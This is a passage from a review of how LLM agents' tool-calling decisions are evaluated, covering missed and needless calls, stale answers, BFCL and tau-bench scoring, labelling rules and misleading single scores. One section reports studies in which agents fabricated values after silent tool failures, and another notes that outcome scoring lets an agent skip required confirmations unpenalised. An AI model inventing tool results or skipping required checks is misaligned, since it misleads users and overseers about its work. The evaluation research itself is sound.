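The answers and the scoring both varied in this way. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at a setting that makes its answers differ between attempts. They ran the open models at a setting that largely removes this variation, but GPT-4o, which scored the answers, could still judge similar claims differently. To separate real gains from luck, researchers could repeat each answer several times, choose the policy using some of the attempts and score it on the rest. Until someone does this, the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is best read as an upper limit on what better decisions could have gained over always searching.

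The study's results on other tasks are a stronger objection to always calling. On 500 real questions that people had put to ChatGPT, GPT-OSS scored 0.57 when it chose whether to search, 0.53 when it never searched, and 0.45 when it always searched. On 314 short factual questions, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.66 to 0.57 when it had to search every time. Wu and colleagues also replaced the search engine with a calculator and gave the models simple word problems containing very large numbers. Five of the seven models scored lower when they had to use the calculator than when they could choose, and Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.28.

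When the task was only to multiply two very large numbers, the calculator raised Gemma's score from 0.01 to 1.00. Calling tools readily works well when a model can't do the task alone and can use what the tool returns. Many of the 500 names on the list were obscure, so a model often couldn't handle them alone, which helps explain why compulsory searching did so well there.

### Answers that go out of date

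An agent can also miss a call because it has already made one. Suppose a user asks for a share price, receives it, and asks again three hours later. The old price is still in the conversation, so the agent can repeat it without looking it up again. This kind of missed call is especially hard to notice because the figure came from a reliable source and was once correct.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents judge when to repeat a tool call in *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. They wrote one example conversation for each of 34 kinds of task, from share trading to airline baggage rules. They then used GPT-4o to generate more from these examples and kept the 725 that passed their quality checks. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result if that result was still accurate. The researchers varied how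 much time passed before this question. The gap was about three seconds, three minutes or three hours for share prices, and about three minutes, three days or three months for baggage rules, which change more slowly.

Six people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept only the cases on which at least five agreed. That left 1,147 cases where people wanted a new call and 232 where they thought the old result was enough. The score was the average of recall and no-call accuracy, so an agent that always called or never called would get 50%.

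Without timestamps on the messages, the best of 12 models scored just over 60%. OpenAI's models, which included o3 and o4-mini, made no new call in most cases. Not calling was right in at most 232 of the 1,379 cases, so if "most" means more than half, a model that behaved this way missed at least 40% of the new calls that people wanted. Ministral-8B made the opposite error and called the tool almost every time.

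A model without timestamps can't detect that three hours have passed, so the software around it is partly responsible for these missed calls. But adding timestamps helped only a little, raising the best score to about 65%. With timestamps, all the models called tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Worked examples of when to call again improved o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most of the other models.

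The published version, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026), extended the test to 18 models and again found that none scored above 65% with timestamps. Even telling the models how much time had passed, so they didn't have to calculate it from timestamps, improved a few of them by at most four points. Training on people's preferences was more promising.

On these cases, a rule of always calling the tool again would have matched people's judgement 83% of the time. That figure depends on the mix of cases, which the researchers did not design to match ordinary use. In a conversation where most follow-up questions arrive within seconds, the same rule would cause many unnecessary lookups. The evidence for calling readily is strongest for facts that change quickly, where people wanted a fresh lookup and many models reused the old result.

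### When the tool returns nothing useful

The case for calling tools readily depends on the agent answering from what they return, but searches can come back empty, especially for obscure facts. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes runs in which every search failed and the system gave no answer, although the same model without tools might have answered correctly from memory. The user can at least see that the answer is missing and look elsewhere.

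Some agents invent an answer even after making the call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies agents that had to call a tool, which rules out missed calls. In some of its tests the tool failed openly, with a timeout or an error message. In others it reported success but returned data that was empty, cut short or corrupted. Agents still stated values that their tools had not returned, when they should have told the user that the lookup had failed. Almost all of the variation in the results depended on whether the failure was open or silent. These inventions may be even harder to find than those that follow a missed call, because the log will show that the agent called the tool when it should have.

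## The case for judging an agent by one score

An agent can make every warranted call and still tell the user something false, as happened when agents invented results after a failed lookup. Some researchers therefore score an agent only on whether it completes the task. A developer can also use this score to decide whether agents should call tools sparingly or readily. Missed calls that matter and needless calls that do damage both cause tasks to fail, so the developer can try both policies and keep the one that completes more tasks.

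### Why researchers want one number

A customer who asks for a refund wants to receive the right amount. She has no reason to care whether the agent looked up her order once or four times, unless the extra lookups keep her waiting. Wang, Qian and colleagues count a harmless extra lookup as a mistake because they are concerned with how a model learns to reason, but it is hard to see why someone using a finished agent would count it as one.

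Labels on single calls are also open to dispute, because an agent can reach the same goal in several ways. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, audited a part of BFCL in which the designers sometimes remove a function the agent needs and expect the agent to tell the user what is missing. But an agent without the function for moving files can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. Those calls are needless by the designers' definition, yet the file ends up where the user wanted it. Liu and Han replayed such attempts by seven models, keeping those that began from the expected state. Depending on the model, 14% to 24% of these attempts produced the same result as the missing function would have.

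Rankings and training need a single number for a more practical reason. If one model has better precision and another has better recall, a leaderboard can't rank them without a weight for each rate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImproveAnyTask*, describe a system that trains a model on a chosen task without human help. After each round of training, it keeps the new version only if the main score for that task has risen. If the system tracked missed and needless calls separately, it would need a rule for trading them off whenever one fell and the other rose, and any such rule would amount to a single score. Choosing between models therefore requires one number in the end, but that number could be a weighted count of the two errors instead of a task score.

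### Scoring the final state

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score a customer-service agent almost entirely by what it leaves in a database. The agent works for a shop or an airline and has a written policy to follow. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In the shop, the agent has 15 tools, of which seven change records and eight do not. When the conversation ends, software computes the reward:

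reward = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first term is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Each term is otherwise 0, and the agent fails the task if either term is 0.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both savings. The agent succeeds if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up any number of products and still succeed. The effect of a needless or missed call on the score therefore depends on what the call does.

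| | Call that looks something up | Call that changes a record |
|---|---|---|
| **Needless call** | No penalty | Task fails if the change is still there at the end |
| **Missed call** | Task fails only if a wrong record or missing information results | Task fails |

This method works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find the ones that needed checking. Even so, four of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs they read through were caused by typos or ambiguities in the instructions. Scoring the final state avoids arguments about individual calls, but someone still has to specify the right result and can get it wrong.

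A reward of 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent behaved properly, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks. Similarly, if an agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, and she happens to be, the missed lookup doesn't affect the score.

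Customers also need an agent that works every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. For a task with *n* recorded attempts and *c* successes, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* successes divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* attempts:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks

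An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%. In the shop, GPT-4o's score fell from 61% for pass^1 to under 25% for pass^8. The measure reveals inconsistency, but it doesn't detect the unchecked refund, because the customer's records are the same on every attempt and a refund that is right by luck once will be right all eight times.

Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o, and researchers have built harder tests with the same design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telephone-support tasks in which the customer can also use tools. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) covers ten fields of work, and its tasks require an average of 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in the original. Longer tasks probably allow more ways to reach the same result, which makes each call harder to label and strengthens the case for scoring the outcome.

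### Combining several tests into a total

BFCL reaches its single score differently, by combining the results of many separate tests into a weighted total. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard test existed before theirs, partly because it is hard to judge when a call is valid. Version 4, the current one, has five scored parts. The weights and item counts below come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of an independent program that runs the test.

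| Part | Weight | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 665 | Searching the web (200) and using a memory store (465) |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 800 | Scripted conversations in a simulated environment |
| Live | 10% | 1,351 | Single requests, with functions that users contributed |
| Non-live | 10% | 1,150 | Single requests, with functions that experts chose |
| Hallucination | 10% | 1,124 | Requests that none of the available tools fits |

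EvalScope prints a demonstration run in which the model qwen-plus scored 35.8% on the agentic part, 37.5% on multi-turn, 85% on live, 85% on non-live and 95% on hallucination. The weighted total is 14.3 + 11.3 + 8.5 + 8.5 + 9.5, or about 52%. The run used only ten items per category, so it is weak evidence about the model, but it shows that the two hardest parts dominate the total.

Despite its name, the hallucination part measures only no-call accuracy. EvalScope lists 240 items from the "irrelevance" category and 884 from a live version of it. A model that never calls a tool gets all of these items right. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that, for this reason, models that are almost never able to call tools do very well on this part.

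Combining the parts corrects for this. A model that never called a tool would earn the 10 points for hallucination and little or nothing elsewhere. A model that called a tool on every request would lose those 10 points but could in principle earn the other 90. Missed calls therefore lower the total much more than needless ones do. That may suit someone who thinks missed calls are worse, but the weights aren't based on any measurement of the harm either error does.

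BFCL also has 16 "live relevance" items, which test the opposite case, where the model should make a call. According to EvalScope, the total leaves them out. The demonstration run is consistent with this, since qwen-plus's 95% for hallucination is the average of its 100% and 90% on the two irrelevance categories and doesn't include its 80% on live relevance. Leaving these items out may be sensible, because there are so few that one answer would move the category's score by more than six points. But the total then has no part that measures recall on its own.

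Missed calls still lower the scores on the other parts, but those scores also reflect other faults. For single requests, BFCL checks each call's function and arguments, so a model fails an item if it makes no call, picks the wrong function or fills in a wrong argument. A score of 85% on the live part could therefore mean that the model missed 15% of the calls, or that it missed none and got some arguments wrong.

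The multi-turn part mixes them further. As Liu and Han explain, an item fails if the model makes no call on even one turn where the reference solution has one. Otherwise, the software compares the model's simulated environment with the reference one and checks that the model has obtained the same information. An item passes only if every turn passes. A model that reported a tyre pressure as "32.0 PSI" failed because the reference answer had "32 PSI". Liu and Han also found defects in 31 of the 800 items, though they did not check every item. In one, the user asks the agent to post a file exactly as it is, but the reference post drops the quotation marks.

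In half of the multi-turn items, one turn lacks a value or a function that the agent needs, so the agent should ask for it or report that it is missing. The scoring software skips that turn. Berkeley's developers checked it for eight days in 2024, then removed the check, explaining that they would test whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. This again judges the agent by outcomes. If it eventually places the right order, its score doesn't depend on whether it asked or guessed first. Liu and Han object that when real money is at stake, a guessed share order may be impossible to undo. In the simulation, a guess lowers the score only if its effects spoil a later turn.

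They also found that when an item failed even though the model had correctly held back on the skipped turn, half of the failures came on a later turn where the model acted but did something different from the reference. Another 28% came before the skipped turn, and 18% came on a later turn where the model made no call. The official score counts all of these as the same failure.

Totals from different papers may not be comparable either. Any category a researcher doesn't run counts as zero in the total, according to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the documentation of Berkeley's own scoring package. *ImproveAnyTask* leaves out web search, which needs a paid service, and rescales the other weights instead. In EvalScope's calculation, web search makes up half of the agentic part, or 20% of the total. A model that scored 70% on everything else would therefore get 56%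 under Berkeley's rule and 70% after rescaling.

The weights matter even more when developers train on the total. The system in *ImproveAnyTask* chooses which fault to work on by estimating how much fixing it would raise the main score. In BFCL's total, one multi-turn item counts for 0.0375 of a point (30/800), while an item that no tool fits counts for 0.009 on average. If both kinds of error were equally common and easy to fix, such a system would work on the multi-turn items first.

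A sensible defence is to publish the score for each part beside the total, as *Agent-Reflex* (2026) does. It notes that a model can get almost full marks on non-live items and fail the multi-turn ones. Separate scores can also show that models with equal totals make opposite errors, or that training improved one part and worsened another. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), for example, a model improved on multi-turn items while its no-call accuracy on non-live items fell from 88.8% to 75.0%.

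### Plotting success against cost

If a score counts only finished tasks, an agent can make any number of harmless lookups without lowering it, and can even raise it slightly by making a very large number of calls. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) therefore argues that evaluations should control for cost, and plots each agent's success rate against its cost. The best agents, those that no other agent matches or beats on both measures, form the Pareto frontier.

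Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks at $0.20 each, B completes 76% at $0.05, and C completes 77% at $0.15. None beats another on both completion rate and cost. But an operator who sent half the tasks to A and half to B would complete 78% at an average of $0.125, which is better than C on both. *AI Agents That Matter* draws the frontier to include such mixtures, so C falls below it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applied this kind of plot to nine benchmarks. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, reached it on seven. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on the frontier. Spending more money often didn't improve success, but that doesn't show that the expensive models made needless calls, because cost also depends on the model's price.

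The choice of unit also affects which agents are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in three of eight benchmarks when usage was measured by the amount of text processed, but in only one when it was measured in dollars. For judging calls, counting the calls themselves would be more informative. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) records success, text processed and tool calls for each task. If two agents run on the same model and complete the same tasks, but one makes four calls per task and the other makes eleven, the plot shows the difference without anyone having to label the calls.

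The plot answers the objection that outcome scores ignore waste, but it can make a missed call look like an improvement. An agent that refunds a customer without checking her eligibility costs less to run because it skips the lookup, and its success rate doesn't fall as long as the refund turns out to be right.

The plot also doesn't show which agent on the frontier is best, because that depends on how much a completed task is worth to the operator. If it is worth *V* dollars, A yields 0.80*V* − 0.20 dollars per task and B yields 0.76*V* − 0.05, so A is better only when a completed task is worth more than $3.75. An online shop answering questions about opening hours might choose B, while an airline rebooking stranded passengers would probably choose A.

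## What makes a tool call needed

Measuring precision and recall requires a rule for deciding which requests need a tool call, whereas scoring an agent only by its results does not. Both measures compare the agent's calls with a label on each request, and the rule determines that label. Some researchers base the label on the request itself, some on whether the model could have managed without the tool, and some on whether the tool improved the answer.

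For many requests, these rules all give the same result. A call to look up the weather in Paris, for example, is usually warranted under any of them. For arithmetic, the results differ. Suppose a user asks an agent with a calculator for 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13, a sample problem from *To Call or Not to Call*. The answer is 433,845,652,500. Almost anyone would use a calculator for this, but whether a language model needs one depends on the rule and often on the model.

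### Labelling the request

The simplest rule labels each request as needing a tool or not, and uses the same label for every model. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023) built an early test this way in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*. To get requests that need a tool, they collected descriptions of 390 ChatGPT plugins and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write requests that each plugin could serve. They took requests that need no tool from three existing collections of language tasks, common-sense questions and general instructions, and checked both sets by hand. The model under test then saw one request at a time and answered yes or no to whether it needed a tool.

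Huang and colleagues concluded that most of the eight models they tested, all now long outdated, had a poor sense of their own limits. Later work gives some reason to doubt that the test measured this. In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the test's 1,040 questions to GPT-4-turbo. The model agreed with the test's labels for whether a tool was needed 61.3% of the time with a bare instruction, and 84.4% of the time with a prompt that explained why a model might need tools and gave five examples. The longer prompt didn't improve GPT-4-turbo's ability to answer the questions themselves, so many of its original errors probably came from not knowing what the test's designers counted as a need.

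Asking a model whether it needs a tool can also change whether it calls one. Cheng and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator, then repeated the test but first asked whether a tool was necessary. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about whether to call the calculator on 49% of the problems. Its yes-or-no answers are therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when a user just gives it a problem.

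Li and colleagues add that the older test never showed models which tools were available. Their replacement has 7,000 questions and includes longer conversations, lists of tools and cases where the necessary tool is missing. It still gives each request a single label for all models.

*When2Call*, the test by Ross and colleagues, also puts the tools in view. They started from requests that users had contributed to the Berkeley leaderboard and had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, sort each one by what it would take to answer it. The categories were public data, a calculator, a specialised tool, real-time information and a database. They discarded requests that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could in principle answer alone, including the calculations. Each remaining request could then produce three test questions:

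- The original request, for which the right response is a tool call.
- A version that leaves out a detail the tool requires, for which the right response is a follow-up question.
- A new question on a related subject that none of the tools can answer, for which the right response is to admit this.

Every question comes with prewritten versions of these three responses and of a direct answer. The researchers treat the response with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice. They couldn't get these probabilities for closed models such as GPT-4o, so they let those models reply freely and had another model classify the replies.

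The direct answer is always wrong, so every question has a clear answer key. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects only one kind of tool use. They left out calculations because a calculator improves accuracy but takes extra time and computing power, and users differ on whether that is worth it. They suggest that a test with such requests would have to let users apply their own preferences.

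Some of the remaining questions don't fit the assumption either. One asks for a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park, and a model could give a vague answer that isn't wrong, such as that the trees will grow a moderate amount. The researchers checked 50 of the questions that no tool could answer and found faults in nine, including three that a model could partly answer without a tool. Some of the sorting was also debatable. In their instructions to Mixtral, the researchers gave "Generate a melody in C major" as an example of a request for a specialised tool, although a language model can write a simple tune without one. They classed the driving time from Boston to New York as real-time information, although "about four hours" would satisfy many people.

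Even tests that label requests differ on whether the long multiplication needs a tool. *When2Call* would exclude it as a calculation. *VoxMind* (2026), which describes a spoken assistant, has an evaluator score each training request from 0 to 4 for how much it depends on tools. It lists precise numerical computation as something that raises the score, so the multiplication would count as needing a tool. In the 2023 test, the label would depend on whether the people checking the requests believed that language models could do the multiplication. They could reasonably have said no then, but that answer would be wrong for some models now.

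Labelling requests works best when no model, however capable, could answer without a tool, as with questions about today's weather or the contents of a private database. It also takes little effort and lets researchers compare many models on identical questions. But when a label depends on what language models in general can do, it goes out of date as they improve.

### Labelling by what the model can do alone

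Cheng and colleagues object that a single label ignores differences between models. They argue that earlier tests focused on obvious cases, such as fetching the weather or paraphrasing a paragraph, where those differences hardly matter. They count a tool as needed if the model gets any of *N* unaided attempts wrong, with *N* normally set to 10, and they applied this rule to the TruthfulQA searches described earlier.

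They ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary between attempts. Besides the factual questions, they used 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to products such as 867 × 671 and sums of more than 20 terms. By this rule, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14.4% of the problems, Qwen3-4B for 20.9%, Llama-3.1-8B for 40.6% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52.1%. So on many of the problems, Llama-3.2-3B would need a calculator call that Qwen3-8B would not.

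Models differ in the same way on the long multiplication. Without a calculator, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 99% of the 1,000 similar problems in *To Call or Not to Call*, Qwen3-30B-A3B 42% and Llama3.2-3B 17%. If this multiplication is typical of the set, then in ten attempts GPT-5.5 would probably get it right every time, and Llama3.2-3B would almost certainly fail at least once.

The strictness of the rule matters a great deal for models in between. If a model answers a request correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the rule labels the request as needing a tool with probability 1 − *p*^*N*. Other papers use more lenient rules. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gives the model one attempt and counts a tool as necessary if it fails. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* treats a problem as hard only if the model gets it right in fewer than half of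 eight attempts. These rules can give the same request different labels.

| A tool counts as needed if | Model right 99% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt is wrong | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Any of 5 attempts is wrong | 5% | 41% | 92% |
| Any of 10 attempts is wrong | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Any of 15 attempts is wrong | 14% | 79% | over 99% |
| Fewer than half of 8 attempts are right | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 17% |

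Each cell gives the chance that the rule classifies the tool as needed. With ten attempts, this chance exceeds one half when the model's success rate is below about 93%. The rule therefore works like the confidence level α that Wang, Qian and colleagues proposed, with α at roughly 0.93 but a gradual cutoff. The equivalent α is 0.87 with five attempts and 0.95 with fifteen. The right level depends on how much a wrong answer would matter, since one error in ten may be tolerable in a pub quiz but not in drug dosing.

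Cheng and colleagues measured how a stricter test, with more attempts per question, changes the share of questions that need a tool. Averaged over their four models, the share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator rose from 26.2% with five attempts to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. For the factual questions, the share rose from 22.5% to 28.2% and 31.4%. Making the answers more or less variable had a smaller effect.

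These changes affect the error rates even though the agent's behavior stays the same. A stricter rule adds requests to those that warrant a call and removes none, so for a fixed set of calls, precision can only rise or stay the same. Recall can rise or fall, depending on whether the agent called a tool for the added requests. Precision figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both papers define need by the model's own ability.

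The rule also gives unstable labels in borderline cases. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten attempts. If researchers ran the ten attempts twice, the two runs would give different labels almost half the time. This instability matters less for an average over thousands of problems than for a judgement on a single call.

Ability also depends on how the model is set up. *To Call or Not to Call* limited each reply to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. A model with room to write out the long multiplication step by step might get it right more often and so need the calculator less. But longer reasoning takes time, and a developer might prefer a quick call to several pages of working. The rule still treats such a call as needless if the model can succeed alone, however much reasoning that takes.

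A more basic limitation is that a model's failure without a tool doesn't mean the tool would help. If a model misunderstands a word problem and sets up the wrong calculation, a calculator won't correct that mistake.

### Labelling by whether the tool helped

Wu and colleagues address this in *To Call or Not to Call* by separating need from benefit, which they call utility. For each request, they score the model's answer without the tool and again with it. Benefit is the difference:

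benefit = score with the tool − score without the tool

A positive number means the tool helped, zero means it made no difference, and a negative number means it did harm. Need depends only on the first score. A model needs help if its unaided answer is below an acceptable standard.

For the paragraphs about 500 names described earlier, the researchers sorted the accuracy scores into low (up to 0.1), middle (0.1 to 0.9) and high (above 0.9), and counted a low or middle score without search as a need. Their counts for GPT-OSS-120B give this breakdown:

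| GPT-OSS-120B without search | Better band with search | Same band | Worse band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle score (search needed) | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) | 350 |
| High score (search not needed) | 0 | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) | 150 |

Searching helped in 44% of the cases where the model needed help and did harm in 32% of the cases where it didn't. Across all 500 names, 58% of the answers stayed in the same band. Need is therefore useful for predicting where a search might help, but more than half of the needed searches made no visible difference.

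These figures miss changes within a band. A paragraph that improved from 0.2 to 0.8 would stay in the middle band and count as unchanged. When Wu and colleagues compared the exact scores, searching gave the better answer for 61% of the names, while 31% moved up a band. Some of the gains within a band will be luck, as with the hindsight policy. Luck probably also exaggerates the harm in the lower row, since some of the 150 high scores would have dropped on a second attempt even without a search.

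The harm also depends on what the score measures. The researchers had a model rate the same paragraphs for completeness and relevance on a five-point scale. When GPT-OSS had full marks without searching, a search lowered its completeness rating in 11% of cases and its relevance rating in 8.5%, compared with 32% for factual accuracy.

### Why need limits benefit

The zero in the lower row of the table is there by construction, since no band lies above the high one. The same limit applies to exact scores. If the highest possible score is 1, then:

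benefit ≤ 1 − score without the tool

On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.4 without a tool can gain at most 0.6 from using one, and a model that already scores 1 can gain nothing. This limit applies only to what the score measures. A search might still give the user a source to cite, which an accuracy score would not count.

The multiplication problems show how much of the possible gain each model achieved when it had to use the calculator:

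| Model | Score alone | Score with calculator | Largest possible gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.83 | −0.17 |

The calculator gave the first three models the full possible gain. Llama3.2-3B had the most to gain, but with the calculator it got none of the 1,000 products right, not even the 166 it had got right alone. The calculator was reliable, so the errors came from how the model wrote the expression or used the result.

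### Why benefit is harder to predict

An agent has to decide whether to call a tool before it sees the output, so it can act only on a prediction of need or benefit. Need depends only on the model and the request. Benefit also varies with the quality of the tool's results and the model's skill in handling them. For the "Sky Blue" search, GPT-OSS would have had to predict that the results would lead it to write about a football club.

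Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of the six open models in their study, some to predict need and some to predict benefit. They scored how well each classifier ranked requests, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For GPT-OSS on the 500 names, the score was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for benefit. Across the six models and three search tasks, need was easier to predict than benefit in 13 of 18 combinations. But for Gemma on a set of short factual questions, the classifier for need did no better than guessing.

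Giving the classifiers a description of the search tool improved their predictions of benefit in only 7 of the 18 combinations. This is unsurprising, since a description covers what the tool does in general but not what it will return for a particular request.

The benefit of a calculator can also be hard to predict, even though it always returns the same result for the same expression, because models can misuse it. On 1,319 word problems with very large numbers, requiring Llama3.2-3B to use the calculator corrected 10 of its answers and made 219 correct ones wrong. Predicting the benefit in such a case requires knowing the model's weaknesses with that particular tool. Using a different model, or changing how the software presents the result, could reverse the prediction.

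### How the label changes the verdict

The table applies each rule to the same 1,000 multiplication problems and gives the share for which a calculator call would be warranted. In the first row, all exact calculation counts as needing a tool, in line with *VoxMind*. In the second, a call is warranted if the model's single attempt without the calculator was wrong, and in the third, if the calculator turned a wrong answer into a right one.

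| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the request | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By the model's ability | 1% | 58% | 83% |
| By the result | 1% | 58% | 0% |

When the models could choose, GPT-5.5 used the calculator on 66% of the problems. Judged by the request, all of those calls were needed and the model missed a third of the calls it should have made, so a developer would want it to call more often. Judged by the model's ability or by the result, almost all of its calls were needless and it should call far less. Llama3.2-3B used the calculator on every problem. Its precision was 100% by the request, 83% by its ability and 0% by the result.

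The same effect appears in the web searches, but it is smaller. If GPT-OSS searched for all 500 names, its precision would be 70% judged by need, 61% if any improvement in the exact score counts as a benefit, and 31% if only a move to a higher band counts.

An operator deciding whether to give an agent a particular tool should look at the results, because they reveal cases like Llama3.2-3B's, where a model needs help but the tool makes things worse. Under the ability rule, Llama3.2-3B needs a calculator, but training it to call more often would not improve any answers in this set-up. Ability is the better standard for testing whether a model knows its own limits, since a model can't be expected to know in advance that a search will fail. Researchers have to repeat the measurement for each model and each new version.

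Judging a call by its result can also mislabel a sensible decision. If an agent searches for an obscure name and finds nothing, the call counts as needless under this rule, although searching was reasonable. If an agent guesses that it is 18 degrees in Paris and happens to be right, there is no missed call, because looking up the weather would not have improved the answer. A label based on one pair of answers can therefore reflect luck rather than good judgement. Averaging over many attempts would correct for the lucky guess, because the guess would usually be wrong.

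Judging need by ability or by result requires an answer that someone can grade with and without the tool. That works for multiplying five numbers, but not for sending an email or refunding a customer, which the agent can't do without a tool. For those requests, the label has to come from what the user asked for and the rules the agent must follow, such as a shop's returns policy.

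## What a single score conceals

Once every request has a label, an evaluator can count the four outcomes. Researchers often reduce these counts to one figure, such as accuracy or F1, so that readers can compare systems quickly. But two systems can get the same figure while making opposite errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that reported gains on benchmarks often obscure failures that recur across evaluations.

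### The same F1 from opposite errors

Cheng and colleagues publish all four counts for each model they tested, so readers can calculate any score from them. The top four rows of the table show their counts for the 4,000 arithmetic problems, using ten unaided attempts to define whether a problem needs the tool. The rates below are calculated from these counts.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
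| Needed calls made (TP) | 438 | 419 |
| Needed calls missed (FN) | 140 | 1,204 |
| Needless calls (FP) | 1,526 | 335 |
| Correct no-calls (TN) | 1,896 | 2,042 |
| Base rate of need | 14% | 41% |
| Call rate | 49% | 19% |
| Recall | 76% | 26% |
| Precision | 22% | 56% |
| No-call accuracy | 55% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 58% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost identical F1 scores, and their accuracy differs by only three points. But Qwen used the calculator on half the problems, mostly without needing it, while Llama missed three quarters of the calls it needed. A developer would therefore want to reduce Qwen's calls and increase Llama's.

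The scores match because F1 adds needless and missed calls together, regardless of how many there are of each, and the models made similar numbers of needed calls. Qwen made 1,526 needless calls and missed 140, for a total of 1,666 errors. Llama made 335 needless calls and missed 1,204, for a total of 1,539.

The base rates differ even though both models faced the same problems, because Cheng and colleagues define need separately for each model. Qwen needed the calculator for 578 problems and Llama for 1,623. This difference accounts for most of the gap in precision between Qwen (22%) and Llama (56%). If Qwen had needed the calculator as often as Llama did, with the same recall and no-call accuracy, its precision would have been about 54% and its F1 about 0.63. This estimate is rough because a harder set of problems might also change how readily Qwen calls the calculator. Still, the gap in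 precision does not show that Llama is much better at choosing when to call.

Even a single model can get nearly the same F1 from opposite errors on different tasks. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.35 on the TruthfulQA questions with a search engine, almost the same as with the calculator, but its recall with the search engine was 32% and its no-call accuracy was 82%. It called the calculator too often and the search engine too rarely, so a general instruction to make fewer calls would probably have helped with arithmetic and hurt its performance on factual questions.

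*To Call or Not to Call* also warns that an overall accuracy figure would hide differences between models. GPT-OSS was fairly good at judging when it needed help but poor at judging when a tool would provide it, while GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need for help.

### What a system can score without any judgement

One way to test a score is to compute it for a system that always makes the same choice. A system that never calls a tool is right on every request that warrants no call and wrong on all the others, so its accuracy is 1 − *b*, where *b* is the base rate of need. On Qwen3-8B's labels, that is 86%, compared with 58% for the model's own decisions.

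F1 gives a system that never calls a score of zero, but it can be generous to one that always calls. Such a system misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of all requests that warrant a call, which is *b*. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

Llama-3.1-8B got an F1 of 0.35 by choosing when to call a tool. With a base rate of 0.406, always calling would have given it an F1 of 0.58. The table shows both comparisons for all four models in the study.

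| Model | Accuracy: own choice | Accuracy: never calling | F1: own choice | F1: always calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 86% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 79% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 59% | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 48% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Of the four models, only Llama-3.1-8B had higher accuracy than a system that never calls a tool, and only Qwen3-8B had a higher F1 than one that always does, so none beat both baselines. Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of 0.33 and could have doubled it by calling a tool every time. Without the baselines, a reader might take that score for a poor but real attempt at the task.

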